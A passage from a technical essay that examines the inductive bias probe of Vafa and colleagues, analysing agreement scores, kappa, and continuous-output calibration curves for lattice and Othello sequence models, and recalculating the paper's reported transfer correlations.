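so it is zero whenever the covariance is zero, as for the learner that answers 1 in 80% of datasets.

The rescaled R-IB has the same form as kappa, with chance agreement C fixed at 1/2. This is the agreement expected from a learner that answers by tossing a fair coin, whereas kappa calculates C from the rates at which the learner actually gives each answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that several indices of agreement share this formula and differ mainly in how they calculate C.

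Researchers also use kappa to compare different models, or models and people. Two accurate observers are both right about most images, so they often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to correct for this agreement. Models with the same accuracy can have different kappas. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 both classified 81.2% of a set of silhouettes correctly, but GPT-5.1's kappa with a panel of ten people was 0.432 and Claude Opus 4.7's was 0.329.

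Kappa is undefined when both predictions are constant and equal, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes the same problem for two classifiers that make no errors. For a learner that always answers 1, an undefined value seems more appropriate than the R-IB of 1, because predictions that never change provide no evidence about how the learner extrapolates from labels.

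Kappa also cannot reach 1 when the two rates differ. If one input receives a 1 in 80% of datasets and the other in 50%, their predictions can match in at most 70%. Chance agreement is 0.5, so the highest possible kappa is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. According to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), Cohen recommended dividing kappa by this maximum when judging the strength of agreement, but researchers have largely forgotten this advice. For two inputs in the same state, however, the lower value is appropriate. A learner that followed the state would give both inputs a 1 equally often, so the difference in rates is a failure to respect state.

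Kappa also doesn't remove every kind of agreement unrelated to state. If a learner predicts each dataset's more common label for every input, its predictions all change together from one dataset to the next, so kappa is 1 for every pair. A learner that follows the state also has a kappa of 1 within states, but its kappa between states is 0. A researcher therefore still has to compare kappa within states with kappa between them.

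### States without a labelled example

So far, every dataset has contained an example of every state. When one is missing, it is no longer clear what a perfect learner should predict. Vafa and colleagues define perfection through an oracle, a reference learner that receives the true state. From a set G of permitted functions, it picks one with the lowest average loss ℓ on the dataset:

m*_D = argmin over g in G of (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(g(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

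In the binary case, G contains every function from states to {0, 1}. If no example in D has state s, the value g(s) does not affect the loss, so the formula leaves the oracle's prediction for s undefined.

On the five-position line this hardly matters. The walker spends about 2/13 of its time at each end, so 100 random examples miss a particular end with probability (11/13)¹⁰⁰, less than one in ten million. Othello has far more states. A board that accounts for 1% of the inputs is missing from a dataset of 100 examples with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Two such boards are both missing about 13% of the time.

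The perfect score then depends on how the oracle breaks ties. If it tosses a coin for each unlabelled board, different boards still differ half the time and D-IB is 1. If it answers 0 for every unlabelled board, two unlabelled boards always match, and D-IB for this pair falls to 0.87. Both oracles use only the state, and both have an R-IB of 1. Under the second rule, two rare boards agree more often than two common ones. This contradicts Vafa and colleagues' claim that the oracle's agreement takes only two values in the binary case, one for inputs in the same state and one for inputs in different states.

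A real network has no explicit rule for ties, but it may tend toward a default answer on boards unlike those in its dataset. This lowers its D-IB even if it never confuses two labelled boards. It can also raise R-IB, since two inputs with the same unlabelled board may match only because both receive the default. Kappa does not correct for this if the default is the more common label in each dataset, because the predictions then still vary together from one dataset to the next.

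One way to tell merged states from default answers is to score, in each row, only the pairs whose states both have a label in that dataset. This leaves less data. If two boards each account for 1% of the inputs, only about 40 of 100 datasets would remain for that pair.

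## What the scores found in lattice and Othello models

Vafa and colleagues calculated R-IB and D-IB for networks trained on walks along a line, which they call a lattice, and for networks trained on games of Othello. They compared five architectures. A simple recurrent network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. An LSTM is an RNN with gates that control what the summary keeps. Mamba and Mamba-2 also keep a running summary but update it by a simpler rule that is linear in the old summary. A transformer keeps no running summary and looks back over the whole sequence at every step.

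Each architecture was tested in two versions, one pretrained on next-move prediction and one untrained. The untrained version started from random weights and learned only from the probe's small datasets, so its scores show what the architecture and fine-tuning achieve without pretraining.

### Near-perfect legality, middling scores

Vafa and colleagues checked that pretraining had worked by recording whether each network's most probable move was legal. They report the results beside the scores, which are 1 for a perfect learner. The lattice here has five positions.

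| Pretrained network | Lattice: legal | R-IB | D-IB | Othello: legal | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 100% | 0.574 | 0.803 | 99.2% | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 100% | 0.782 | 0.921 | 99.6% | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 100% | 0.483 | 0.677 | 99.9% | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 100% | 0.571 | 0.866 | 99.9% | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 100% | 0.617 | 0.864 | 99.9% | 0.653 | 0.694 |

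A network could score 100% for legality on the lattice without knowing where the walker was, because staying put is legal at every position and it could always predict "stay". Othello is a harder test. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the colours of discs all over the board, so a network that almost always picks a legal one must have learned a good deal about how moves change the board.

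One version of the paper used 7.7 million moves (roughly 130,000 games) to train the Othello networks, and the other used 20 million games. The figures in the table come from the larger training set. With the smaller one, only 89% to 91.5% of the networks' top predictions were legal.

Comparing the two versions can indicate whether better play comes with a stronger bias toward the board. One measure is the sum R-IB + D-IB, which is 1 for a learner whose agreement does not depend on state and 2 for a perfect learner. The transformer's sum is 1.26 with the smaller training set and 1.33 with the larger one. No network's sum is more than 0.08 higher with the larger set, even though illegal predictions almost disappeared. The comparison is rough because the versions may differ in other ways, such as the boards used in the test.

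### The lattice

The sums for all the networks, with and without pretraining, are as follows. The Othello columns use the smaller training set.

| R-IB + D-IB | Lattice, untrained | Lattice, pretrained | Othello, untrained | Othello, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 1.10 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| LSTM | 1.17 | 1.70 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Transformer | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| Mamba | 1.03 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
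| Mamba-2 | 1.03 | 1.48 | 1.43 | 1.32 |

On the lattice, pretraining raised the sum for every architecture, and most for the LSTM. The LSTM's predictions for two sequences match in 89% of fits when the sequences end at the same position and in 54% when they don't. For the transformer, the figures are 74% and 66%. Learning to predict moves gave the transformer only a weak bias toward the walker's position.

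Vafa and colleagues also varied the length of the line from two to five positions, pretraining new networks for each length. Scores were high on the shortest lines and fell as the lines got longer, and the transformer did worse than the other models at every length. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the same trend across the whole project, with the systems succeeding on the simplest examples but quickly losing this ability as the examples became more complex.

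Part of the decline may occur because next-move prediction does not require a different output for every position on longer lines. On a line of two or three positions, each position permits a different set of moves, so the legal moves identify it. On a line of five, positions 2, 3 and 4 all permit the same three moves, so a network can predict the next move perfectly while giving these positions the same output. It still has to work out the position from the sequence somehow to detect when the walker reaches an end.

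### Why the transformer trails on the lattice

When a recurrent network tracks a state, it has to store whatever it will need later in a running summary, which encourages it to update the state at each step. A transformer can instead recalculate the state from the whole sequence every time. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) call the preference for step-by-step updates an induction bias, after proof by induction, and measure how it affects the amount of data a network needs.

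Their main task was to add a sequence of numbers modulo m, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by m. With m = 2 and inputs of 0 and 1, the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. They searched for the smallest training set from which each network could learn the task, using more than 200,000 training runs in all. When the sequences had up to ten numbers and the networks were given only the final answer, a six-layer transformer needed 549 examples and a single-layer LSTM needed 21. With sequences of up to 20 numbers, the LSTM needed 64, and the transformer did not learn the task even from the largest training set.

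Ebrahimi and colleagues then asked whether learning to handle one sequence length helps with the others. Let N*ₙ be the number of examples needed to learn length n alone, and N*_joint the number needed to learn all lengths up to L together. Their sharing factor is

κ = (N*₂ + N*₃ + … + N*_L) / N*_joint

A κ well above 1 means that examples of one length also help with other lengths. A κ near 1 suggests that the network learns each length separately, and below 1 the lengths interfere with each other. For addition modulo 5, the transformer's κ was near or below 1 in every format. It was lowest, at 0.28, when the network wrote out the intermediate sums after reading the whole sequence. In that format, one transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as separate transformers for each length needed in total. The LSTM's κ was far above 1 when it was trained only on the final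 answer or gave each partial sum as it read. In these two formats, Mamba shared slightly more across lengths than the transformer, but far less than the LSTM.

The lattice scores have a similar order, with the transformer lowest, the LSTM highest and the two Mamba networks in between. The transformer's R-IB could well be low because it shares little of what it learns between walks of different lengths. The lattice inputs are the beginnings of walks of 100 moves, so their lengths range from 1 to 100, and a dataset of 100 examples has about one label per length. If a transformer processes walks of 20 and 60 moves in largely separate ways, training on a label for one has little effect on its prediction for the other, even when both end at position 2. Comparing R-IB for pairs of equal length with R-IB for pairs of unequal length would test this explanation.

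The evidence for it is indirect. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and measured how much data they needed, whereas the probe fine-tunes pretrained networks and measures agreement. They also did not test the simple RNN. The order does not hold in Othello, where the pretrained LSTM has the lowest sum in both versions of the paper. Othello inputs have at most ten moves, so sharing between lengths should matter less there. The board is also much harder to hold in a running summary than a position on a line is.

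### Why the Othello inputs are reorderings of the same moves

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same Othello board. With Black moving first, for example, d3, c3, c4 and c4, c3, d3 produce the same board. But reordering moves doesn't always preserve the board. The sequences f5, f4, c3, d6 and f5, d6, c3, f4 fill the same four squares, yet the first leaves a white disc on e4 and a black one on d5, and the second reverses those colors.

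If inputs come from ordinary games, two sequences will nearly always reach the same board when one is a reordering of the other, and almost never otherwise. A learner that only checks which squares have been played, without working out which discs change colour, would therefore get high scores on both R-IB and D-IB.

Vafa and colleagues tried to block this shortcut. They listed all valid openings of ten moves, randomly picked a board that many of them reach, and kept every valid reordering of the moves that lead to it. The resulting 210 openings all fill the same ten squares, so a learner that checks only which squares are filled can't tell them apart, even when their boards differ.

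But the test inputs also include the shorter beginnings of these openings, from one to nine moves long, which makes 2,100 inputs in total. About nine-tenths of all pairs of inputs differ in length. The shortcut works on these pairs because inputs of different lengths fill different sets of squares, so their boards differ. A learner that treated each set of squares as a separate state, with its own random label, would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of at least about 0.9.

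The short beginnings also produce repeated inputs. Black has only four legal first moves in Othello, so the 210 one-move beginnings contain at most four different inputs. The total of exactly ten times 210 suggests that Vafa and colleagues did not remove the repeats. If they didn't, thousands of the same-board pairs compare an input with itself. The predictions for such a pair match regardless of what the network has learned, which raises R-IB and means that a learner with no sense of the board can have a sum above 1. Such repeats are rare on the lattice, where most inputs are much longer.

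### The untrained Othello transformer

These weaknesses help to interpret the experiment's strangest result, in which an untrained Othello transformer respects the board as well as a pretrained one and distinguishes boards much better. In the version with 20 million games, the pretrained transformer has an R-IB of 0.703 and a D-IB of 0.624. The untrained transformer, which had never processed a game before the probe's small datasets, has 0.708 and 0.843. Its predictions for different boards match in 58% of fits, compared with 69% for the pretrained network and 50% for a perfect learner.

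A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a network learned the board from its training, since a network with random weights can score higher than one that makes legal moves 99.9% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the random network responds mainly to which squares have been played, which is almost enough to identify the board in Othello openings. A transformer's attention layers combine items by taking weighted averages, and with random weights these averages may depend much more on which moves occurred than on their order.

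The same averaging would be a poor way to determine a walker's position on the lattice, because different positions can have the same average step. A walker is at position 2 after 20 moves if it has moved right once more than left, and at position 3 after 40 moves if it has moved right twice more than left. The average step is 1/20 in both cases. This could be why, among the untrained networks, the transformer has the highest sum in Othello and the lowest on the lattice.

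Vafa and colleagues judged the five pretrained Othello networks against a perfect score and read them all as having a weak bias toward the board. Comparing them with the untrained networks instead shows that the effect of pretraining depends on the architecture. With the smaller training set, pretraining raised the sum for the RNN and Mamba and lowered it for the other three, most of all for the transformer. On the lattice, pretraining raised all five sums, so it is much safer to conclude there that it instilled some bias toward the state.

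Vafa and colleagues also write that all the networks did worse in Othello than on the lattice. With the larger training set, this is true of D-IB, although the RNN's difference is tiny. But R-IB is higher in Othello for every network except the LSTM. The repeated inputs may partly explain the higher R-IB scores, so the two sets of scores are hard to compare directly.

### Do the networks group boards by legal moves?

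Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks may be biased toward the set of legal next moves, which they needed during pretraining, rather than toward the board. A network that predicts the next move gains nothing, at that step, from distinguishing two boards that permit the same moves, so it might treat them as the same when it adapts to a new task.

For their first evidence, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the full board, then checked whether each predicted board was exactly right and whether it permitted the same moves as the true one. The legal moves often matched even when the board was wrong. This fits the hypothesis, but a network could show the same pattern for a simpler reason. An exact match requires all 64 squares to be right, while one wrong disc in a corner of the board often leaves the legal moves unchanged. Ruling this out would require comparing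 the networks' errors with the same number of randomly placed errors.

The second test splits D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. If the network groups states by their legal moves, the first part should be lower than the second. The Othello figures again use the larger training set.

| D-IB | Lattice: same legal moves | Lattice: different legal moves | Othello: same legal moves | Othello: different legal moves |
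|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every gap is in the predicted direction. For the Othello transformer, predictions for different boards match in 77% of fits if the boards permit the same moves and in 69% if they don't. Vafa and colleagues report that the gap is statistically significant for all the networks. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results for the LSTM trained on the smaller set, whose two values are 0.447 and 0.448, each with a standard error of 0.035.

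The gaps show that boards with the same legal moves tend to receive more similar predictions, but this tendency explains very little of the low D-IB in Othello. The overall score is an average of the two parts, weighted by the number of pairs in each. For the transformer it is 0.624, almost identical to the 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. The other networks' scores follow the same pattern, and together the scores imply that fewer than 1% of the pairs of different boards share their legal moves. If the transformer separated those pairs as well as the rest, its D-IB would rise by only about 0.001. So when it gives different boards the same prediction, those boards must usually have different legal moves.

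On the lattice, about 40% of the pairs in different states have the same legal moves, so grouping by legal moves could matter more there. If those pairs were as well separated as the others, the LSTM's D-IB would rise from 0.921 to 0.952, about two-fifths of the way to 1, and the transformer's would rise from 0.677 to 0.710, about a tenth of the way.

Even on the lattice, the gap has another possible cause. Positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves, but they are also neighbours. Two different positions in this group are 1.3 steps apart on average, while the other pairs average 2.2 steps. A network that confused nearby positions, regardless of their legal moves, would produce a gap in the same direction. Comparing the pair 2 and 3 with the pair 1 and 2 would help separate the two explanations, since both pairs are one step apart but only positions 2 and 3 have the same legal moves. In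 Othello, boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too.

### Do the scores predict transfer?

The scores would have practical value if they predicted how well a network learns new tasks. Vafa and colleagues tested this with three functions of the Othello board, which the networks had to compute after each move:

- Majority Tiles asks whether black or white has more discs.
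- Board Balance asks whether black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half.
- Edge Balance asks whether black has more discs along the edge.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned all ten networks, five pretrained and five untrained, on each task. They then correlated the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which should be higher for a better bias, with each task's accuracy and with its log loss, which is lower for better predictions. In the version with 20 million games, the correlations for Edge Balance are 0.96 and 0.97. They conclude that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better.

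But they printed the correlations without a sign, and the sign is the opposite of what the claim requires. It can be recalculated from the published tables. These are the values for the smaller training set:

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Ratio | Edge Balance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.240 | 0.987 | 18.5 | 96.3% |
| RNN, pretrained | 0.558 | 0.845 | 3.6 | 96.7% |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.506 | 0.672 | 1.5 | 96.5% |
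| LSTM, pretrained | 0.649 | 0.448 | 1.2 | 98.1% |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.714 | 0.840 | 4.5 | 96.8% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.668 | 0.593 | 1.6 | 98.3% |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.342 | 0.933 | 5.1 | 97.6% |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.597 | 0.734 | 2.2 | 98.6% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.490 | 0.936 | 7.7 | 97.2% |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.590 | 0.732 | 2.2 | 99.0% |

The correlation between the last two columns is −0.54, and the published figure is 0.543. For Majority Tiles and Board Balance, the recalculated correlations are −0.45 and −0.75, and the published figures are 0.442 and 0.752. The small differences in magnitude come from rounding. On all three tasks, networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate.

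With the larger training set, the same calculation for Edge Balance gives correlations of −0.96 with accuracy and +0.97 with log loss. These are so extreme because of one network, the untrained RNN, which has a ratio of 22.8 and an accuracy of 81.6%. Every other network is at least 95.2% accurate. An outlier that far from the rest can produce a correlation near 1 or −1 almost by itself. Without the untrained RNN, the correlation with accuracy is −0.43.

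The untrained RNN's ratio is high because its predictions are close to independent coin tosses, which puts its D-IB near 1, where the ratio is unstable. But the correlation stays negative without this network, at −0.38 in the smaller-set calculation. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, gives −0.41 with all ten networks included.

R-IB alone fits the claim better. Its correlation with Edge Balance accuracy is about +0.77 for the larger training set and +0.44 for the smaller one. This is weak support because constant answers also score well on R-IB, and the ten networks are only five architectures, each with and without pretraining. Pretraining improved accuracy on every task for every architecture, and with the smaller training set it also raised R-IB for all but the transformer, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between pretrained and untrained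 networks. The sum R-IB + D-IB correlates at only −0.16 with Edge Balance accuracy in the smaller set. Both versions of the paper keep the original claim, and no correction seems to have appeared.

The transformer shows the conflict most clearly. With the larger training set, pretraining raised its accuracy on Majority Tiles from 75.4% to 95.6%, the biggest improvement of any network on that task, while its D-IB fell from 0.843 to 0.624. Pretraining evidently gave it something useful for computing functions of the board, even though its score on the probe got worse.

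This may be because the probe labels boards at random, while the labels in the transfer tasks depend on disc counts. A perfect learner in the probe must treat even two boards that differ by one disc as unrelated, but in the transfer tasks, changing one disc rarely changes the label. A network that gives similar boards similar predictions would therefore have a lower D-IB in the probe and do well on the transfer tasks. The results for the smaller training set are consistent with this explanation, since D-IB correlates negatively with Edge Balance accuracy (−0.51).

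## Continuous outputs: predictability, distance and correlation

R-IB and D-IB count matching predictions, which does not work when the outputs are continuous. A network that predicts forces might output 0.412 for one input and 0.413 for another. These predictions don't match, but if they stay that close in every fit, the network is treating the two inputs alike. For such outputs, Vafa and colleagues use a more general form of the probe, which measures how well one prediction can be computed from another.

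### Predictability, the oracle and the calibration curve

Let a be a fitted copy's prediction for one held-out input xᵢ, and b the same copy's prediction for another input xⱼ. With 100 datasets, each pair of inputs yields 100 pairs of numbers (a, b). A predictor h takes a and returns a guess at b, and a loss ℓ measures how wrong the guess is. The analyst specifies a family H of permitted predictors and uses the one with the lowest average loss. Vafa and colleagues define the extrapolative predictability of the pair as minus that loss:

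Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min over h in H of E_D[ℓ(h(a), b)]

Each pair of inputs can have its own h, but the same h must serve for all the datasets.

The benchmark for the network's value is again the oracle, the reference learner that receives the true state. With continuous outputs, the oracle's set G of permitted functions can no longer contain every function of the state. If it did, the output at one state would provide no information about the output at a neighbouring state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of K-Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most K times the distance between two states. For planetary orbits, they used linear functions. Applying the same formula to the oracle's predictions gives its predictability, I*.

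The last step is to group the pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and average the network's value within each group:

IB(s₁, s₂) = E[Î(X, X′) | s₁ ≤ I*(X, X′) ≤ s₂]

Plotting these averages against the oracle's values produces a calibration curve. If the network extrapolates exactly as the oracle does, the curve lies on the 45-degree line.

Under these definitions, Î is a negative loss and can't exceed zero. The paper's groups start at zero and go up, so only perfectly predictable pairs would belong to any of them. The paper's implementation avoids this problem by using the Euclidean distance between predictions, which is never negative. It computes the distances for 2,000 held-out inputs, divides the range of the oracle's distances into 20 bins of equal width, and averages the network's distances in each bin. The simplest fix for the definitions is to replace Î with the loss L = −Î throughout.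 A loss of 0 then means that one prediction determines the other, and a higher loss means that the other is harder to predict from it.

With this convention, a curve above the line at its left end means the network makes different predictions for inputs that the oracle treats as nearly the same, which corresponds to a low R-IB. A curve below the line at its right end means the network makes similar predictions for inputs that the oracle treats as different, which corresponds to a low D-IB. If the network's predictions are unrelated to the state, the curve is flat.

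Computing the curve doesn't involve comparing the network's prediction for an input with the oracle's prediction for that input. A network that always returned the oracle's answer with the opposite sign would have the same distances as the oracle and lie on the line. A researcher therefore also has to check that each fitted copy reproduces the labels in its own dataset.

### What the permitted predictor does

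The choice of H matters a great deal. In the orbit experiment, H contained only the identity, which guesses that b equals a, and the loss was the squared error. The mean of a squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, so

L_identity = E[(a − b)²] = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b) + (E[a] − E[b])²

If the outputs are 0 and 1, (a − b)² is 1 when the predictions differ and 0 when they match, so the loss is the share of datasets in which they differ. This is how the binary scores follow from the general probe.

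Now let H contain every straight line, h(a) = α + βa. For any slope β, the best intercept α makes the average error zero, and the remaining loss is

Var(b) − 2β Cov(a, b) + β² Var(a)

This is smallest when β = Cov(a, b)/Var(a). Substituting that slope gives

L_line = Var(b)(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between a and b across datasets. Dividing by Var(b) leaves 1 − ρ², which is the same whether a predicts b or b predicts a. Permitting straight lines therefore turns the probe from a measure of distance into a measure of correlation.

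With a still more flexible H, the loss can be zero even when the two predictions are unrelated, because the 100 values of a are usually all different and a sufficiently flexible curve can pass through all 100 points. To use such a family, a researcher would have to fit h on some datasets and calculate the loss on others.

### An oracle with linear outputs

A simple case shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose each state is a vector u and its label is w · u. Each dataset has its own weight vector w, whose entries are drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Once it has as many linearly independent examples as u has dimensions, an oracle restricted to linear functions recovers w exactly.

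For two inputs in states u and v, the oracle's predictions are a = w · u and b = w · v. Their means are zero, their variances are |u|² and |v|², and their covariance is u · v. Therefore

L_identity = |u − v|²

ρ = (u · v)/(|u||v|)

With the identity, the loss is the squared distance between the states. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. The table below compares the state (1, 0) with four others.

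| Other state | Squared distance | Correlation | Straight-line loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The opposite state (−1, 0) is the farthest from (1, 0), but its straight-line loss is 0. Any linear function that gives 5 at (1, 0) gives −5 at (−1, 0), so one prediction determines the other. Vafa and colleagues expect inputs in similar states to be more predictable from each other than inputs in different states. This holds when the identity is used to predict one output from the other, but not when any straight line is allowed. Reporting ρ instead of ρ² keeps the sign of the correlation, which distinguishes (0.8, 0.6), with a correlation of 0.8, from (−1, 0), with a correlation of −1.

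Even the signed correlation cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (2, 0), because it depends only on direction. If the state were a single positive number, such as the walker's position on the line, every pair of states would have a correlation of 1 under these labels, and the test would be useless. Adding a random constant c to each dataset's labels would fix this, because the outputs would then be w · u + c, and their correlations would depend on how far apart the positions are.

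The weights in the orbit experiment were not evenly random. The state there has six dimensions, for relative position, relative velocity and the two masses. For each dataset, Vafa and colleagues drew 50 weight vectors and kept the one whose outputs best preserved the ranking of distances between states. This favours weights that point in the directions in which the states differ most. With M = E[wwᵀ], the oracle's loss becomes

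L_identity = (u − v)ᵀ M (u − v)

which is a squared distance that counts some directions more than others. The comparison with the oracle is still fair, since both learners get the same labels. But a component that barely affects the labels also barely affects the curve. The simulated planets orbit up to 42 times as far from their sun as Earth does from ours, while none has more than a thousandth of our sun's mass. The paper does not mention putting the components on a common scale. Without that step, a network that ignored the planet's mass would do almost as well on the test as one that tracked it.

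### Scale, offsets and fixed preferences

A network can track the state perfectly and still miss the oracle's values, or match some of those values without tracking the state. The next table shows four ways of changing the oracle's predictions for the states (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6).

| Change to the predictions | Mean squared difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Multiply every prediction by 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.8 |
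| Add a random constant to each dataset, with variance 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Always add 1 to one input's prediction | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Add independent noise to each prediction, with variance 0.43 | 1.26 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the predictions by 0.3 leaves all correlations unchanged but reduces every distance to 0.3 of the oracle's. On a plot of distances, the calibration curve becomes a straight line through the origin with a slope of 0.3, so the network seems to merge states that it orders and spaces correctly. The curve's shape helps distinguish shrinking, which lowers the slope but keeps the line straight, from a failure to track the state, which produces a flat curve that does not start at zero.

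Shrinking may well happen in practice. Stopping the fine-tuning early can leave the outputs close to where they began. Networks also tend to predict something close to a constant for unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on inputs that differed more and more from the training data, such as rotated digits or drawings in place of photographs. As the difference grew, the predictions moved toward the constant that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For squared error, that constant is the average training label.

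Kang and colleagues traced this to the networks' internal signals. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the directions that a layer's weights respond to, so the signal gets weaker from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds. Those constants produced roughly the average label. There were exceptions, including adversarial inputs (inputs altered on purpose to fool a network), and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict exactly when the effect occurs. The probe's held-out sequences come from the same source as its labelled ones, so they are not unfamiliar in quite this sense. But with only 100 labels, many held-out sequences may still be far from any labelled example.

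A network that falls back on the average label shrinks its predictions and also adds an offset, since the average label differs between datasets. The offset cancels in a − b and leaves the distances alone. The correlations all rise, because every prediction in a row of the table moves up or down together. If the states are vectors of length 1 and the offset has variance V, a correlation ρ becomes

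(ρ + V)/(1 + V)

With V = 1, a correlation of −1 becomes 0 and a correlation of 0 becomes 0.5, so uncorrelated inputs look moderately related.

Subtracting from each row its average over the held-out inputs removes the offset completely, but it also removes anything real that the inputs had in common. For example, if each of the walker's five positions has an independent random label, a perfect learner's predictions for different positions have a correlation of 0. If the positions are equally common among the held-out inputs, subtracting the row averages changes this correlation to −1/4, although the learner has not changed.

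Brain researchers face the same problem when they correlate patterns of activity recorded under different conditions. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* shows that the subtraction changes the correlations relative to each other and warns against interpreting the results as measures of similarity. It recommends working with the original data in most cases. The probe can avoid the problem by also subtracting the row averages from the oracle's predictions, an option brain researchers don't have. The perfect learner and the oracle then both have a correlation of −1/4, and the comparison between them is still valid.

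Fixed preferences affect the distances instead. Suppose the state is the walker's position and the labels are w times the position, with w random as before. The oracle's loss for positions 1 and 4 is (4 − 1)² = 9. A learner that ignores its dataset and always outputs the position also has a loss of 9 for this pair, and its calibration curve lies exactly on the 45-degree line. When the state has several dimensions, one fixed output can't reproduce all the distances, but it can still add to them. Subtracting each input's average across datasets reveals the problem, because this learner's predictions all become zero. The correlation includes this subtraction, so it is undefined for this learner.

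After both subtractions, the squared distances determine the covariances, and vice versa. Correlations discard only the scale, so it makes sense to report them together with the distances. If the correlations match the oracle's and the distances are too small by a constant factor, the network has the right bias but shrinks its outputs.

### How many datasets are enough

*The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015) used the covariance of many extrapolations to infer people's biases before the probe was developed. Participants saw part of a curve and continued it. For every pair of points, the researchers estimated the covariance as the average product of the values at the two points minus the product of their averages. An estimate from a single continuation usually looks nothing like the true covariance, but Wilson and colleagues found that even a small number of continuations can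 recover a wide range of covariances.

They also tested the method in a simulation with an artificial learner whose covariance they knew. The learner extrapolated from data generated by a process with a different covariance. As the number of extrapolations grew, the estimate converged on the learner's covariance rather than the data's, as a measure of bias should. From one extrapolation, the method recovered only the fine detail and missed the dependence between distant points.

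In one experiment, 40 people continued a step function. The covariance of their answers showed blocks, as one would expect if people continued the curve in steps. But Wilson and colleagues calculated it only from answers that took between 50 and 200 seconds and varied by no more than 3 units, and choosing answers that vary little may have made the blocks clearer. Everyone also saw the same data, so the covariance, unlike the probe, reflects differences between people. If half of them always continue upward and half always downward, the covariance is large even though nobody's answer depends on the data. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that treating different people as samples from one common learner is not entirely correct.

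Kirsch (2023), in *Black-Box Batch Active Learning for Regression*, used the same estimate for trained models, in order to decide which unlabelled inputs were most worth labelling. For K fitted models with predictions aₖ and bₖ at two inputs, it is

Ĉ(a, b) = (1/K) Σₖ (aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄)

where ā and b̄ are the averages over the models. The method needs only the predictions, so it also works for models whose internals are inaccessible, and Kirsch reports good results from a small number of models.

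Kirsch's models can differ in their random seeds or in the resampled data they are trained on. Resampling one dataset tells us less about bias than drawing new datasets. Two resamples of the same data typically share about 63% of their distinct examples, and whatever both models learn from the shared examples goes into the averages ā and b̄, which the covariance leaves out. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) warns of a similar problem in cross-validation, where each model trains on all but one part of a dataset. With five parts, any two models share three quarters of their training examples, including any errors in the labels. The paper recommends training on disjoint parts when there is only one labelled dataset. The inductive bias probe avoids the problem by drawing a new function for every dataset.

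A correlation estimated from 100 independent datasets has considerable sampling error. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, the standard error is about (1 − ρ²)/√99, or 0.10 for a true correlation of 0 and 0.04 for one of 0.8. A 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.20 around an estimate of 0, and from about 0.72 to 0.86 around an estimate of 0.8. Even if no inputs were related, roughly 90,000 of the almost two million pairs would have an estimated correlation beyond ±0.2, so a list of the most strongly correlated pairs would consist largely of chance correlations.

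Squared distances are no more precise. Their standard error is about 14% of their value (√(2/100)), so a squared distance of 4 has a standard error of 0.57. Much of this error cancels in the calibration curve if the network and the oracle are fitted to the same datasets. If the 100 weight vectors happen to be unusually long, both sets of distances increase. A network that copied the oracle perfectly would lie on the line however few datasets were used.

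Averaging over many pairs reduces the error less than one might expect, because the pairs aren't independent. One unusual dataset changes a whole row of the table and with it every pair. The standard remedy is to resample by dataset:

1. Draw 100 rows from the table at random, with replacement, so that some rows appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take the same rows from the oracle's table.
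3. Recompute the whole calibration curve, or all the correlations, from these rows.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and use the spread of the results as the margin of error.
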